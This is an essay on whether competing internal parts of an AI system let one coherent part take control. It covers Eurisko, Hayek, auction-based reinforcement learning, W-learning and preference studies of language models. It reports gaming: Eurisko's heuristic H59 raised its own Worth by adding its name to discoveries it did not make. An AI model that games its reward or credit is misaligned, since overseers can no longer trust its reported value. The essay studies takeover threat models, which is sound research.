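Some theorists have designed reasoning systems that contain a market. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) presents a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical claims before anyone has proved or refuted them. For example, a reasoner might give a 10% chance that a distant digit of π is a 7. In the algorithm, each claim has a share that pays $1 if the claim is true and nothing otherwise. The share's price is the probability the system assigns to the claim.

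The traders are simple programs that buy and sell shares according to fixed strategies. Each day the algorithm does three things:

1. A *trading firm* combines the traders' strategies, and adds one more trader to the list each day. Traders further down the list start with less weight. The first trader's $1 version has a weight of 1/4, and the tenth trader's has a weight of 1/2,048.
2. A *budgeter* scales down any trade that could cost a trader more than its budget, judging by what the system has proved so far. A trader that has used up its budget can no longer trade.
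3. A *market maker* studies the combined strategy and sets prices at which it can earn almost nothing. It can earn at most 50 cents on the first day, 25 cents on the second and so on, so it never earns as much as $1 in total.

Suppose the share for "this digit is a 7" cost 10 cents and the share for "this digit is not a 7" cost 80 cents. A trader could buy both for 90 cents and be sure of getting $1, without knowing anything about π or even what the claims mean. To prevent such profits, the market maker has to set prices that add up to about $1. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the system's probabilities become fully consistent in the limit.

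Bad traders lose influence in this system, which is consistent with the takeover argument, but no good trader takes control. As soon as a trader finds a reliable source of profit, the market maker changes the prices and the profit disappears. The whole system becomes coherent even if each trader recognises only one kind of mistake. So internal competition can make a system coherent by making exploitation unprofitable, without giving control to the most coherent part.

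The algorithm's rules also guarantee several things that a mind may lack. Budgets carry over from one day to the next without being reset. The market maker has access to every strategy before it sets prices. An outside process keeps producing proofs, which eventually settle many bets, whereas no proof will ever show whether the presentation part should prefer charts to tables. Traders can use their winnings only for more trading, so they can't rewrite the market maker.

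Garrabrant and colleagues don't present the algorithm as practical. It is extremely slow, and there is no general way to compute how long it needs to become reliable about a given claim. It also has no method for choosing what to think about, so it leaves open who controls that choice.

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023) describes a system that makes decisions through an internal market. For each decision, the system holds an auction among hypotheses, each of which recommends an option and promises a certain reward. The hypothesis that promises the most wins, but none may promise more than its wealth. The winner pays what it promised and receives the reward that its recommendation brings. If it promises 0.7 and the option brings 0.5, it loses 0.2. A hypothesis that keeps promising more than its recommendations bring runs out of wealth and stops winning.

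In this system, a hypothesis can use its wealth to gain control, but it spends that wealth in doing so. A rich hypothesis can win many auctions in a row, but it will stay rich only if its recommendations are as good as it promised. It also doesn't exclude the others permanently, because every hypothesis receives an allowance regardless of its results. The allowances shrink toward zero, but the total each hypothesis receives grows without limit, so even one that has lost everything will eventually be able to bid again. For instance, a hypothesis that received 1/*t* credits in round *t* would collect about one credit between rounds 100 and 272, and another between rounds 272 and 739.

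### What a part could save

An AI system without an explicit market has no official currency, so it is unclear what a successful part would accumulate. There are three candidates, which differ mainly in how long they last.

The first is a budget within a task, such as computing time or a limited number of steps. A part that gains more of the budget can do more until the task ends. If every task starts with an even split and the accurate part in the repeated bet makes 20 bets per task, it will typically end each task with 60% of the credits, even after a thousand tasks and 20,000 bets. Restoring the even split protects less when tasks are very long, since 228 bets in a single task would typically bring the accurate part to 99%.

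A small advantage can become total control only if gains carry over almost completely from one task to the next. Stored memory can carry them. For example, the experiment part might write a note to give experiments priority, and the system might read it at the start of its next task. If the whole advantage carried over, the accurate part would typically have 92% of the credits after six tasks. But notes can be incomplete, and the system may ignore them. If enough were lost between tasks to shrink a lead of four to one to two to one, and a lead of nine to one to three to one, the accurate part's typical share at the end of a task would level off at about 69%, however many tasks followed.

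The network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, last longer than either. A change in the weights could make one part stronger in every future task. But many systems keep their weights fixed while they work, so a part that gains from many internal trades has no direct way to use those gains to change the weights. Training can change them, but a separate rule determines what it strengthens.

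Even a lasting currency may not lead to takeover. If parts have fixed budgets that they can't transfer, the coherent part can't accumulate credits. An income that parts receive regardless of results can also keep the loser solvent. The victim of the internal money pump loses three credits per cycle, so an income of three credits per cycle would cover its losses. But if the coherent part received the same income and saved everything, it would gain six credits per cycle, and the victim's share of all credits would still shrink toward zero.

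To stop the share from shrinking, the income has to come from the parts' existing wealth. If the system collects 5% of each part's credits after every round of the repeated bet and divides them equally, the accurate part pays more to the other part as its wealth grows, and its average share stays below 60%. To prevent takeover, a designer therefore doesn't have to prevent every bad trade, because regularly returning a small part of the gains may be enough. Systems in which parts pay one another and no money enters or leaves lack this protection unless their rules include such a payment.

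### What training rewards

Training usually scores what the whole system does, not how its parts divided the credits. Suppose users rate the research assistant's reports. When the experiment part has won 90% of the computing time, the results are excellent, but the reports get 5 out of 10 because nobody can follow them. When the two parts share the time equally, the reports get 8. Training would then shift influence back to the presentation part, even though the experiment part won every internal trade.

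Training could also favour the winner. If users cared only about results, training might strengthen the experiment part until the presentation part had no influence left. But it would do this because the experiment part was useful to the users, and it would do the same if that part had never traded or had lost every trade.

*Agency and Coherence*, a short forum post with the epistemic status "spitballing", argues that selection favours coherence in two stages. It starts with hypothetical creatures that copy themselves and respond to situations with random reflexes. Some go in circles, while others happen to have reflexes that move them steadily toward a useful state, and these leave more copies. Once coherent creatures are common, they start to exploit the incoherent ones, which makes incoherence a greater disadvantage than it was in a world of lifeless matter.

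The second stage is close to the takeover argument, but it involves separate creatures that reproduce, and a part of a network doesn't leave copies of itself when it wins a trade. The post also notes that a model usually trains alone, without clever rivals to exploit it, so the pressure toward coherence is weaker, though even this weaker pressure will add up if training continues long enough.

But training pressure may correct the victim's weakness rather than change its share of control. The post quotes Yudkowsky, who describes training that stops a system from making losing trades like Alice's with apples and oranges. He thinks this training makes all the little pieces of the system more consistent with one another. If he is right, a coherent part would tend to have less to exploit. But training would correct only losses that affect the system's behaviour, so an internal money pump that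 wastes nothing might survive.

### The cost of coherence

Coherence may also slow an agent down. A commenter on *Agency and Coherence* compares an agent that takes one unit of time per step and is never incoherent with an agent that takes only 0.99 units but is incoherent in 1% of its steps. According to the commenter, the less coherent agent wins on average in tasks of up to 68 steps. Its chance of making no mistake over 68 steps is 0.99^68, or about 50.5%, so it finishes first slightly more often than not. At 69 steps, the chance falls below half.

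That calculation applies to winning a single race. If a mistake ruins the whole task and the goal is to complete as many tasks as possible, the careful agent does better on tasks with two or more steps. On two-step tasks, it completes 0.5 tasks per unit of time, while the faster agent completes about 0.495. Speed matters more if mistakes are easy to correct or if the first answer settles the outcome.

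The commenter accepts that the comparison changes once a coherent agent can exploit incoherent ones, because it can then seek out and benefit from their mistakes. But a coherent agent has to arise first, and it may be at a disadvantage until then. The commenter adds that all real agents are somewhat incoherent, since each step they take has some chance of error.

A part of an AI system may have to check its plans using the same computing time it is trying to accumulate. In the repeated bet, the accurate part gains about 2% a round. If working out the true probability uses more than 2% of its credits each round, the part that simply bets half each way will end up with nearly all the credits.

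## AI systems built from competing parts

Since the 1980s, programmers have built AI systems whose parts have separate stakes, such as a score, a bank balance or a claim on the next action. Researchers can check whether any part of these systems gained at the others' expense, and how. Some parts did, usually because the rules rewarded them for the wrong thing.

### Claiming credit

Eurisko, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat, searched for new ideas in areas such as set theory, chip design and a war game about spaceships. It used rules of thumb called heuristics, such as "if an operation has often been useful, try to generalise it", and could invent new ones. As Lenat explains in *EURISKO* (1983), the program gave each concept and heuristic a Worth between 0 and 1,000, which was supposed to measure how useful it had been. When several heuristics applied to a task and nothing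 else distinguished them, Eurisko gave priority to those with a higher Worth, so a heuristic could gain influence by raising its Worth.

One of the first heuristics that Eurisko invented, H59, soon had a Worth of 999. Lenat was excited but couldn't see what was so good about it. He monitored it closely and found that whenever the system made a valuable conjecture, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers. A LessWrong entry points out that this would make Eurisko use the heuristic more often.

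H59 gained influence by repeating one act that happened to raise the number the system used to decide which heuristics to trust. It had no plan and didn't offer any other part of the system a bad trade. A heuristic with incoherent aims would have gained just as much by repeating the same act.

Lenat found this kind of trick hard to prevent, because the heuristics could change all of Eurisko's code, including any safeguard he added. He eventually moved a small amount of code to a level that the rest of the system couldn't modify.

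Another heuristic told Eurisko to delete all machine-made heuristics, on the grounds that they were terrible. Eurisko had made this heuristic itself, so it was among the first deleted. A part that planned ahead would have exempted itself, but planning ahead about one's own code is difficult. Lenat had deliberately let Eurisko modify the code that controlled it, and he reports that this always led to bugs.

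He also corrected Eurisko from outside while it was designing fleets for the war game. After every twelve hours or so of machine time, he went through its results, removing heuristics he considered invalid and rewarding those he liked. A heuristic that had gained influence in a dubious way might therefore lose it at the next review.

John Holland's classifier systems, developed in the same period, tried to assign credit through payments among many simple rules that bid for the right to act. *Decentralized Reinforcement Learning* (Chang, Kaushik and colleagues, 2020) describes Holland's "bucket brigade", in which each winner paid its bid to the winners of the previous step. A rule that helped set up a later success could therefore earn something, even though the reward came only at the end.

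The weakness was in how the rules shared that reward. According to *Evolution of Cooperative Problem Solving in an Artificial Economy* (Baum and Durdanovic, 2000), many rules were active at once and usually divided the reward, so a rule could profit just by being active at the right moment. Suppose four useful rules share a reward of 100, getting 25 each. A fifth, parasitic rule joins them, contributes nothing and interferes so often that the system earns the reward only 80% of the time. The expected reward falls to 80, and each rule now gets 16 on average. The four useful rules together lose 36. The parasite gets 16 of that, and the other 20 is reward the system no longer earns. The parasite will thrive if being active costs it less than 16.

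Baum and Durdanovic think this is why classifier systems rarely achieved stable chains of more than a few rules. Even perfectly consistent useful rules could lose, because the system gave them no way to exclude the parasite.

### Property and conserved money

Eric Baum tried to remove such parasites by giving the parts property rights. His program, Hayek, is a population of small programs called agents, each with its own money. Baum called the first version, from 1996, a "laissez-faire economy of idiots", since no agent needs to understand the whole problem. The later version that he built with Igor Durdanovic follows three principles:

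- Some agent owns everything. In practice, one agent at a time owns the whole world that the system is working on. Only the owner may act on it, sell it or collect a reward from it.
- Sales are voluntary. An owner who doesn't want to sell can outbid everyone else, which costs nothing because it pays itself.
- Agents can't create or destroy money by trading. What one agent pays, another receives.

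Agents buy the world from one another at auction. Each agent works out what it would do with the world and how much the result would be worth, then bids that amount or all its money, whichever is less. The highest bidder pays the previous owner, carries out its actions and waits for a buyer. The first buyer has no previous owner to pay, so its payment leaves the economy. Agents also pay a very small tax on computing time. Rich agents produce mutated copies of themselves and take a share of the copies' profits. The system removes any agent whose money falls below its starting capital.

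Hayek's main test was a puzzle with four stacks of coloured blocks. One stack is a template. The system has to copy its colours onto another stack by moving one block at a time, and then declare that it has finished. If the copy is right, the reward equals the height of the template. Three kinds of agent evolved: "cleaners" removed misplaced blocks, "stackers" added correct ones and "closers" declared the puzzle finished. With a ten-block template, the payments might look like this:

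| Agent | Pays | Receives | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaner | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| Stacker | 5 | 9 | 4 |
| Closer | 9 | 10 | 1 |

A parasite can't profit here. If it buys the world for 5 and does nothing, the next agent will pay only about 5, and the tax leaves the parasite slightly poorer. If it does enough damage that the next agent will pay only 3, it loses 2. Baum and Durdanovic argue that under these rules, once the other agents make only profitable trades, a newcomer can earn money only by increasing what the system earns from the world.

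Hayek began with random programs. In its best run, it learned to solve almost 90% of puzzles with 200-block templates and three colours. Solving them took hundreds of agents acting one after another, with no reward until the end. The other methods tested solved puzzles of at most eight blocks. A built-in instruction that counted how many blocks were already correct gave Hayek some help in its best run. Without it, one version still solved puzzles of about 50 blocks.

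Baum and Durdanovic also broke their own rules on purpose, and sometimes by accident.

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Agents can obtain money that nobody paid | They exploit the source of money and stop cooperating on the puzzles |
| A high tax drains money from the economy | The population collapses into essentially random agents |
| The winner of each auction is random, with higher bids more likely to win | The system never solves more than six blocks |

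The last change, which researchers on classifier systems had recommended, means that an owner can no longer refuse a sale. Suppose the right agent bids 9 at every step and an unhelpful one bids 1. The right agent then has a 90% chance of winning each auction. It wins ten in a row about 35% of the time and a hundred in a row about 0.003% of the time, which makes long chains of cooperation practically impossible.

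Baum and Durdanovic write that "irrational agents are exploited and go broke". This happens in Hayek much as the takeover argument describes, with bad traders losing their money to better ones and then disappearing. But no single agent took over. The system that solved the large puzzles contained a thousand or more agents, most of them stackers, and the stackers still needed closers to bring in the reward.

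An agent could have seized control for a while by buying the world and refusing to sell. Suppose it has 100 credits and pays 5 for the world in each puzzle. If nobody richer outbids it, it can decide everything until the puzzle ends. But if it doesn't complete the puzzle, it gets no reward, so it loses 5 credits each time and can do this at most 20 times. In Hayek, an agent has to pay for control, and keeping it is profitable only if the agent is better than any possible buyer at earning the reward. A part that valued control for its own sake would need another source of money to keep buying it.

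### Selling the next step

Chang and colleagues wanted to prove that an economy like Hayek's can lead to the best decisions for the whole system. They also let the parts learn how much to bid, instead of waiting for good bidders to evolve. At each step:

1. Every part sees the current state and bids for the right to act on it.
2. The highest bidder wins, but pays only the second-highest bid.
3. The winner acts, which produces a new state, and collects any reward that follows.
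4. The parts bid for the new state, and the winner of the previous step receives the highest of these bids.

A winner's profit is therefore

r + γb′ − p

where r is the reward, b′ is the highest bid for the new state, p is the second-highest bid for the old one, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later income count for a little less.

When the winner pays the second-highest bid, the parts have no reason to bid strategically. For example, say winning is worth 0.8 to a part. If its strongest rival bids 0.6, the part pays 0.6 whether it bids 0.7 or 0.8, so lowering its bid gains nothing, and bidding below 0.6 would lose it a profit of 0.2. If the rival bids 0.9, the part could win only by paying more than winning is worth to it. Its best policy is therefore to bid exactly 0.8, and it doesn't need to guess the other bids. When every part bids the total reward it can expect the system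 to earn after it acts, the highest bidder is also the part that should act.

But this auction breaks Hayek's rule about money, because the seller receives the highest bid while the buyer pays only the second-highest, and nobody pays the difference. Chang and colleagues studied the effect in a chain of six states, where a system that keeps moving right reaches a goal worth 0.8. Suppose the "left" part, in the state before the goal, expects the next winner to bid 0.9 for the state to the left, although that winner will pay only 0.7. Moving left then earns 0.9, more than the 0.8 for reaching the goal. In the experiment, the "left" part did learn to outbid the "right" part, and a system in this position can go back and forth without ever reaching the goal. Chang and colleagues call this a market bubble.

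A part can also keep control by bidding far more than control is worth to it. Suppose the right to act is worth 1 to one part and 2 to another, but the first bids 100 and the second bids 0. The first wins and pays nothing. The second could outbid it only by paying 100 for something worth 2, so neither has a reason to change its bid. The less useful part therefore acts every time, which is a small takeover. Like Schelling's buyer, the winner profits from an extreme commitment, and being more consistent wouldn't help the loser.

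The remedy for both problems is to give every part a clone that can do the same thing. Two clones value a state equally and bid about the same amount for it. The second-highest bid is therefore close to the highest, and the buyer pays roughly what the seller receives. Clones also make absurdly high bids expensive. In the main experiments, each pair of clones shared one bidding network, so if one bid 100, the other would too, and the winner would pay about 100 for something worth 1.

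Chang and colleagues tested the design on several small problems:

- In a single choice between four actions worth 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, parts with clones learned to bid closest to the true values.
- In the six-state chain, systems without clones failed to find the best route. The fastest learner had clones and also passed on to the seller only what the buyer had paid.
- In a task where the best policy was to alternate between two states, a system without clones could get stuck in one of them, because the part that kept it there outbid the part that would have moved it on. Adding clones led to a better result.
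- In a simulated building with two rooms, the parts were ready-made skills for opening a door, reaching a green goal and reaching a blue one. When the reward moved from green to blue, the economy adapted considerably faster than a single learner that chose among the same skills.
- In an image task, parts that could rotate or shift a picture worked together to straighten distorted handwritten digits, and a fixed classifier then recognised about 93% of them.

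These are toy problems, and each result averages only three or five runs. The takeover argument also requires that a part can accumulate wealth, which these parts can't do. A part's profit determines what it learns but isn't saved for later bids, so a part that has lost money for a thousand rounds may bid as high in the next round as one that has always made a profit. A part can win more auctions by bidding better, but it can't use past profits to buy control of the system.

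### Ten times the reward

Bids can also decide who acts without anybody paying anything. Mark Humphrys, a computer scientist at Cambridge, designed a method of this kind in the 1990s for robots that have several goals at once. In the system that Humphrys describes in *W-learning*, modules with goals of their own compete directly for control of one robot. Each module learns how much future reward it can expect from every action. It then bids the amount it expects to lose if the robot obeys another module:

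W = Q(the action it wants) − Q(the action the robot takes instead)

Here Q is the module's estimate of the reward that will follow an action. The robot obeys the module with the highest W.

Humphrys calls this strategy "Minimize the Worst Unhappiness". It can give a different result from obeying whichever module expects the highest reward. Suppose one module expects a reward of 100 if the robot obeys it and 99 if not, while another expects 10 if obeyed and 0 if not. The robot obeys the second module, because the second would lose 10 if ignored and the first only 1. Humphrys notes that a module will also build up a high bid if it would merely miss the chance of a reward, without any harm.

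Bidding seems to protect a weak part well, because the part wins whenever it has enough at stake in a decision, but the bids have to be in a common unit. For example, a household robot might have a vacuuming module, which loses 4 points whenever the robot waits, and a quiet module, which loses more points the more the noise disturbs people.

| Situation | Vacuuming module's bid | Quiet module's bid | Robot's action | Vacuuming bid with rewards × 10 | Robot's action then |
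|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody is home | 4 | 0 | Vacuums | 40 | Vacuums |
| Someone is cooking | 4 | 1 | Vacuums | 40 | Vacuums |
| Someone is reading | 4 | 6 | Waits | 40 | Vacuums |
| Someone is asleep | 4 | 20 | Waits | 40 | Vacuums |

After a programmer multiplies the vacuuming module's rewards by ten, that module controls the robot in every situation. Its preferences are the same as before, because the unit of a utility function is arbitrary, and the quiet module is no less consistent. An observer who compared the robot's behaviour before and after might well conclude that the vacuuming module had outmanoeuvred the quiet one, although the behaviour changed because the programmer changed a single number in the code.

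Hayek's agents have less room for this, because they can bid only money they have, and they can earn it only from the reward or from one another. An agent that claimed its 5 credits were 50 would still have only 5 to spend. Someone still has to decide how much reward each achievement earns, and that decision sets the relative scale of the agents' incomes.

Separate modules may still be worth using. *Action Selection methods using Reinforcement Learning* (Humphrys, 1996) compared eight ways of choosing between them. *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives* (Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues, 2022) compared specialist modules with a single learner that combines all its needs into one reward, and found that the modules had advantages.

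### No neutral arbitrator

A designer might try to avoid the problem of scale with an arbitrator that uses only each module's ranking of the actions. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that, with at least three options, no method of combining rankings into one consistent ranking can satisfy all of these conditions:

- It works whatever the individual rankings are.
- If everyone prefers A to B, so does the combined ranking.
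- Whether the combined ranking places A above B depends only on how each individual ranks A against B.
- No individual's preferences always prevail.

Majority voting, for instance, meets every condition except the one ruling out cycles, and it produced a cycle for the three parts and their chair. Letting the arbitrator see the modules' numbers doesn't help if those numbers have no common unit.

The designer therefore has to give something up. The result of Nash bargaining doesn't depend on the units of each module's rewards, but it does depend on the disagreement point, which is the outcome if the modules fail to agree. Nash bargaining therefore drops the condition that only A and B matter when comparing A with B. W-learning assumes that the units are comparable, so whoever sets the rewards decides how much each module's loss counts. The designer could instead give the arbitrator its own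 reward and let it learn which module to obey in each situation. Multiplying the vacuuming module's rewards by ten would then give it no lasting advantage, but the arbitrator would become the most powerful part of the system, and its reward would decide what the robot did.

None of these arbitrators is neutral, so some part will usually do better under one than under another. If the vacuuming module wins under W-learning but loses under majority voting, its win is better evidence about the arbitrator than about the module.

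### Favourites without motives

Control can concentrate in a few parts of a system even when none of the parts has goals. Many large language models are *mixture-of-experts* networks, in which a small component called a router sends each piece of text to a few of many subnetworks, called experts. Training mainly improves the experts that the router uses. Suppose there are eight experts, and by chance one of them handles 14% of the text early in training, more than its even share of 12.5%. It gets about 12% more training than the average expert, so it improves faster, and the router then learns to use it even more. If nothing stops this, a few experts may end up processing nearly all the text while the rest remain almost untrained, which engineers call *routing collapse*.

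To prevent this, they add a penalty to the training objective when the experts' workloads are uneven, limit how much text an expert may process at once, or directly lower the router's scores for busy experts and raise them for idle ones. All of these methods work like the small tax in the repeated bet, which returned part of the winner's gains to the loser.

In routing collapse, a small early lead grows into lasting control, which is the pattern the takeover argument predicts. But the favoured expert has no preferences, makes no trades and may have started out no better than the other experts. A graph of one part's rising influence would look the same whether the cause was routing collapse or a coherent part exploiting the others.

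### Consistent losers

Reward scale, credit-assignment rules and ownership rules explain which part won in most of these systems. Coherence is harder to assess, partly because the designers built so much of it in. A module in W-learning attaches a number to every action, so its preferences in any one situation can't form a cycle. Chang's parts likewise bid a single number for each state. Because the parts bid in numbers, they can be inconsistent only from one occasion to another.

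Hayek's random programs had more room for inconsistency, but agents in its economy lose credits by overpaying, not by being inconsistent. Imagine an agent that consistently bids 7 credits for a state it can resell for 5. It loses 2 credits each time it wins. Another agent bids 3 or 4 for the same state, depending on some irrelevant detail, and makes a profit of 1 or 2 whenever it wins. The inconsistent agent will outlast the consistent one, although a third agent that always bid 4.90 would soon take most of its business.

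A proper test would put two parts into the same economy with equal money, the same reward scale, the same abilities and the same access to the code, and make only one of them inconsistent. The inconsistent part's bids could be right on average but vary with the context, so that accuracy wouldn't explain any difference in results. If the consistent part's share kept growing and the other part never recovered, that would be evidence for the takeover argument. None of these experiments made that comparison. Equal access to the code matters because, as H59 shows, a part that can write its own name on other parts' work doesn't need to win any trades.

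## Whether current language models contain such parts

Baum gave the agents in his Hayek system separate accounts, and Humphrys gave his modules separate rewards, but nobody builds rival parts into an ordinary language model. If a model has such parts, they formed during training, and researchers have to find them. Most of the relevant studies measure how consistent the whole model is, which is only indirect evidence about its parts.

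### One utility function for 500 outcomes

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, offer some of the best evidence that a language model can behave like a single coherent agent. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as "You receive a pet parrot". They showed 23 models two descriptions at a time and asked each model to answer only "A" or "B" to indicate which state it would prefer. They asked about each pair in both orders and counted how often the model chose each state. Because 500 states form 124,750 pairs, they used a program to choose the pairs likely to be most informative.

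They then fitted a utility function to the answers. It gives each outcome an average utility μ and a spread σ, since a model doesn't always answer the same question the same way. The predicted probability of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose the parrot has an average utility of 1 and some other outcome has 0. If both have a spread of 0.5, the model should choose the parrot about 92% of the time. If both have a spread of 1, it should do so about 76% of the time.

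In more capable models, the fitted utilities predicted choices better and the choices contained fewer cycles. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of randomly chosen triples formed a cycle, compared with the 25% expected if each choice were made by coin toss.

A low rate of cycles doesn't rule out exploitation, because a money pump needs only one. The 500 outcomes form about 20.7 million triples, so a rate of 1% would leave roughly 207,000 cycles. An exploiter would still have to find a cycle in which the model would give something up for each swap. Mazeika and colleagues asked models only to state their preferences, without having to give anything up.

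A model can also lose without cyclic preferences. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) therefore defines separate measures for transitivity and for *monotonicity*, which requires a model to rank an investment above one with a lower return and higher risk. A model that fails the monotonicity test could lose from a single bad trade.

Researchers also can't tell a gap in a model's preferences from indifference by forcing it to choose. Mazeika and colleagues treat more decisive answers as a sign of completeness, but a model that must answer "A" or "B" will choose even if it has no preference. To tell a gap from indifference, researchers could add a small bonus to one option, as with the egg and the album, and ask again.

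Other results cast doubt on how far the fitted utilities govern behaviour. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the outcome with the highest fitted utility just over 60% of the time. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten lives in the United States for one in Japan, yet it may reject such a preference if asked directly. Perhaps one part handles comparisons and another follows a rule about treating people equally, but a single process that responds differently to different questions could produce the same answers.

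A model that is consistent at one moment may still be exploitable over time. When GPT-4o chose between $1,000 immediately and another sum up to five years later, a hyperbolic curve fitted its answers much better than an exponential one. The hyperbolic curve fitted larger models' answers better than smaller models'. The owner of the winter coat also discounted the future hyperbolically. However, one payment was always immediate, so the test didn't show whether the models would change their preference between two future payments as both drew nearer.

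### The order of the options

*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) cites several earlier studies in which language models' judgements changed with the wording of a question or the order of the options. In one, models compared answers to a baseline, and the resulting rankings depended on which baseline the researchers used.

Mazeika and colleagues average over the order in which the options appear. Suppose a model chooses the parrot 95% of the time when it comes first and 45% of the time when it comes second. The average is 70%, which a utility function can easily fit. But a part that decided which option came first could change the model's usual answer, and the average hides this weakness.

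In the extreme case, a model always answers "A". Each outcome then wins half its comparisons, so the model seems indifferent between all 500, although it follows a fixed rule. Averaging is a reasonable way to find out what a model tends to prefer across formats. Assessing the takeover argument also requires measuring how much those preferences vary, because a coherent part could exploit that variation.

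### Several orderings in one model

Chawla and colleagues tested whether inconsistent answers are noise around a single ranking. They gave seven open-weight models pairs of items from four sets of 50 and asked which joke was funnier, which person an out-of-control car should hit, which city had more people or which isotope had the longer half-life. They presented every pair in both orders and with four wordings, and randomized the option labels.

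If the noise is independent and has the same distribution for every item, someone who chooses A over B 80% of the time and B over C 70% of the time should choose A over C at least 80% of the time. In nearly every case, the models broke this rule more often than such noise could explain. The violations remained when the researchers held the wording and order fixed. One model, GPT-OSS 20B, tended to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly tended to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

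This doesn't fully contradict Mazeika and colleagues, whose utility function allows more noise for some outcomes than for others. Suppose A's utility is always 2 and B's is always 1, while C's averages 0 with a spread of 4. The model would choose A over B every time, but A over C only 69% of the time. That breaks the rule even though one utility function produced all the choices. Uneven noise can't produce a cycle like the one with the athlete, though, because the model should still choose the outcome with the higher average utility more often.

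Chawla and colleagues propose that a model contains several consistent rankings and uses each with some probability. They fitted up to five rankings and calculated an effective number of rankings from their weights. Two equally common rankings count as 2, while a split of 90% to 10% counts as about 1.4.

| Model | Moral choices | Jokes | City populations | Half-lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
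| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 2.00 | 2.18 | 1.99 |

To check that the extra rankings didn't just fit noise in the data, the researchers hid a fifth of the pairs at a time and predicted the models' choices on them. In most cases, several rankings predicted these choices at least as well as a single ranking. The improvement was largest for moral choices and half-lives, and small or absent for jokes and city populations.

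These rankings may not be the parts in the takeover argument, though they resemble them, because models also have several rankings on factual questions. OLMo 3 7B had an effective number of 4.86 rankings for city populations, and it is hard to see what motive would make a model exaggerate the size of a city. In DeepSeek-R1 14B, two of the rankings put Denver third among the 50 cities, while the most common ranking put it 41st. Chawla and colleagues attribute this to persistent confusion about particular cities. If confusion can produce several rankings of cities, it may also produce several moral rankings, so those are weak evidence that a model has several motives.

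Estimates close to five rankings are also less reliable, because in tests on artificial data the method recovered up to four rankings well but did worse with five. The researchers also note that nobody has independently confirmed the rankings, and that noise affecting several comparisons at once could look like multiple rankings. They say the models behave as if they had several rankings, and make no claim about the mechanism.

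The method also assumes that each ranking is consistent, so it can't identify an incoherent part. Suppose a model uses three rankings of tasks equally often: X > Y > Z, Y > Z > X, and Z > X > Y. It will choose X over Y, Y over Z, and Z over X two-thirds of the time each. A single part that prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X, but makes the opposite choice a third of the time, would make the same choices at the same rates.

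Asking all three questions in one conversation might distinguish these possibilities. A model that picked one consistent ranking and kept it throughout the conversation would never produce a cycle. The single part would produce a cycle about a third of the time if its mistakes were independent. But the model could also adjust its later answers to match its earlier ones, so researchers would have to vary the order of the questions and put unrelated tasks between them.

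### Consistent and inconsistent errors

A model that chooses consistently between two short descriptions may still behave erratically in a long task. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, studied this by giving models the same questions many times and dividing their errors into two kinds:

error = bias² + variance

*Bias* is how far the average result is from the intended one, and *variance* is how much individual results differ from that average. The researchers define *error-incoherence* as variance divided by total error. It is 0 if a model always makes the same mistake and 1 if its errors are entirely inconsistent.

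For programming tasks, they counted which automatic tests each attempt passed. The calculation for a single test shows how the measure works.

| Attempts that pass | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.09 | 10% |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 50% |
| 90% | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 90% |

With one test, error-incoherence equals the pass rate, so a program that nearly always works is scored as more incoherent than one that nearly always fails. *The Hot Mess of AI* combines many tests, which weakens this connection, but the measure still describes the kind of error, not how often errors happen. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* makes a similar criticism. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would be almost completely "incoherent" though it was hardly ever wrong, while a broken model that always gave the same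 answer would be perfectly "coherent".

Hägele and colleagues did their research in summer 2025, so it doesn't cover the strongest models of 2026. Their main experiments used Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, with at least 30 attempts at each question. They tested models on scientific and general-knowledge questions, 500 programming tasks, and questions about safety. On a safety question about being disconnected, Sonnet 4 switched between the two possible answers on almost every attempt. The researchers chose this example because it was among the most variable.

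Longer reasoning went with higher error-incoherence in all these settings. Harder questions usually take longer, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question, splitting them at the median amount of reasoning. For the programming tasks, they split attempts by the number of actions instead. The longer attempts had much higher error-incoherence but were about as accurate as the shorter ones. Difficulty alone therefore doesn't explain the difference, though whatever made an attempt inconsistent might also have made it long.

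Larger reasoning budgets slightly lowered error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4. Averaging several answers lowered it more. In a test with o4-mini, variance was inversely proportional to the number of answers averaged, while bias stayed the same. For example, if bias² and variance are both 0.2, error-incoherence is 50%. Averaging four answers reduces variance to 0.05 and error-incoherence to 20%.

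Among Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters, larger models' errors were less incoherent than smaller models' errors on easy general-knowledge questions. On the hardest questions, larger models' errors tended to be more incoherent, although this trend was noisy. Gemma 3 models showed the same tendency on the hardest questions, but Llama 3 models did not.

They also trained small networks, with between 47,000 and 5 million parameters, to imitate a program that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the networks got larger, bias fell much faster than variance, meaning they learned where to go sooner than how to get there reliably. A larger network can therefore learn the right objective before it becomes a consistent optimiser, but this task had only one objective and no rival motives.

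Error-incoherence differs from the incoherence in the takeover argument. The pizza diner's preferences form a cycle, yet her choices have no variance if she always accepts the same swaps. If a model alternated at random between two coherent motives, its choices could vary a lot. The error-incoherence score therefore doesn't show whether any part of a model is incoherent.

### A shared channel

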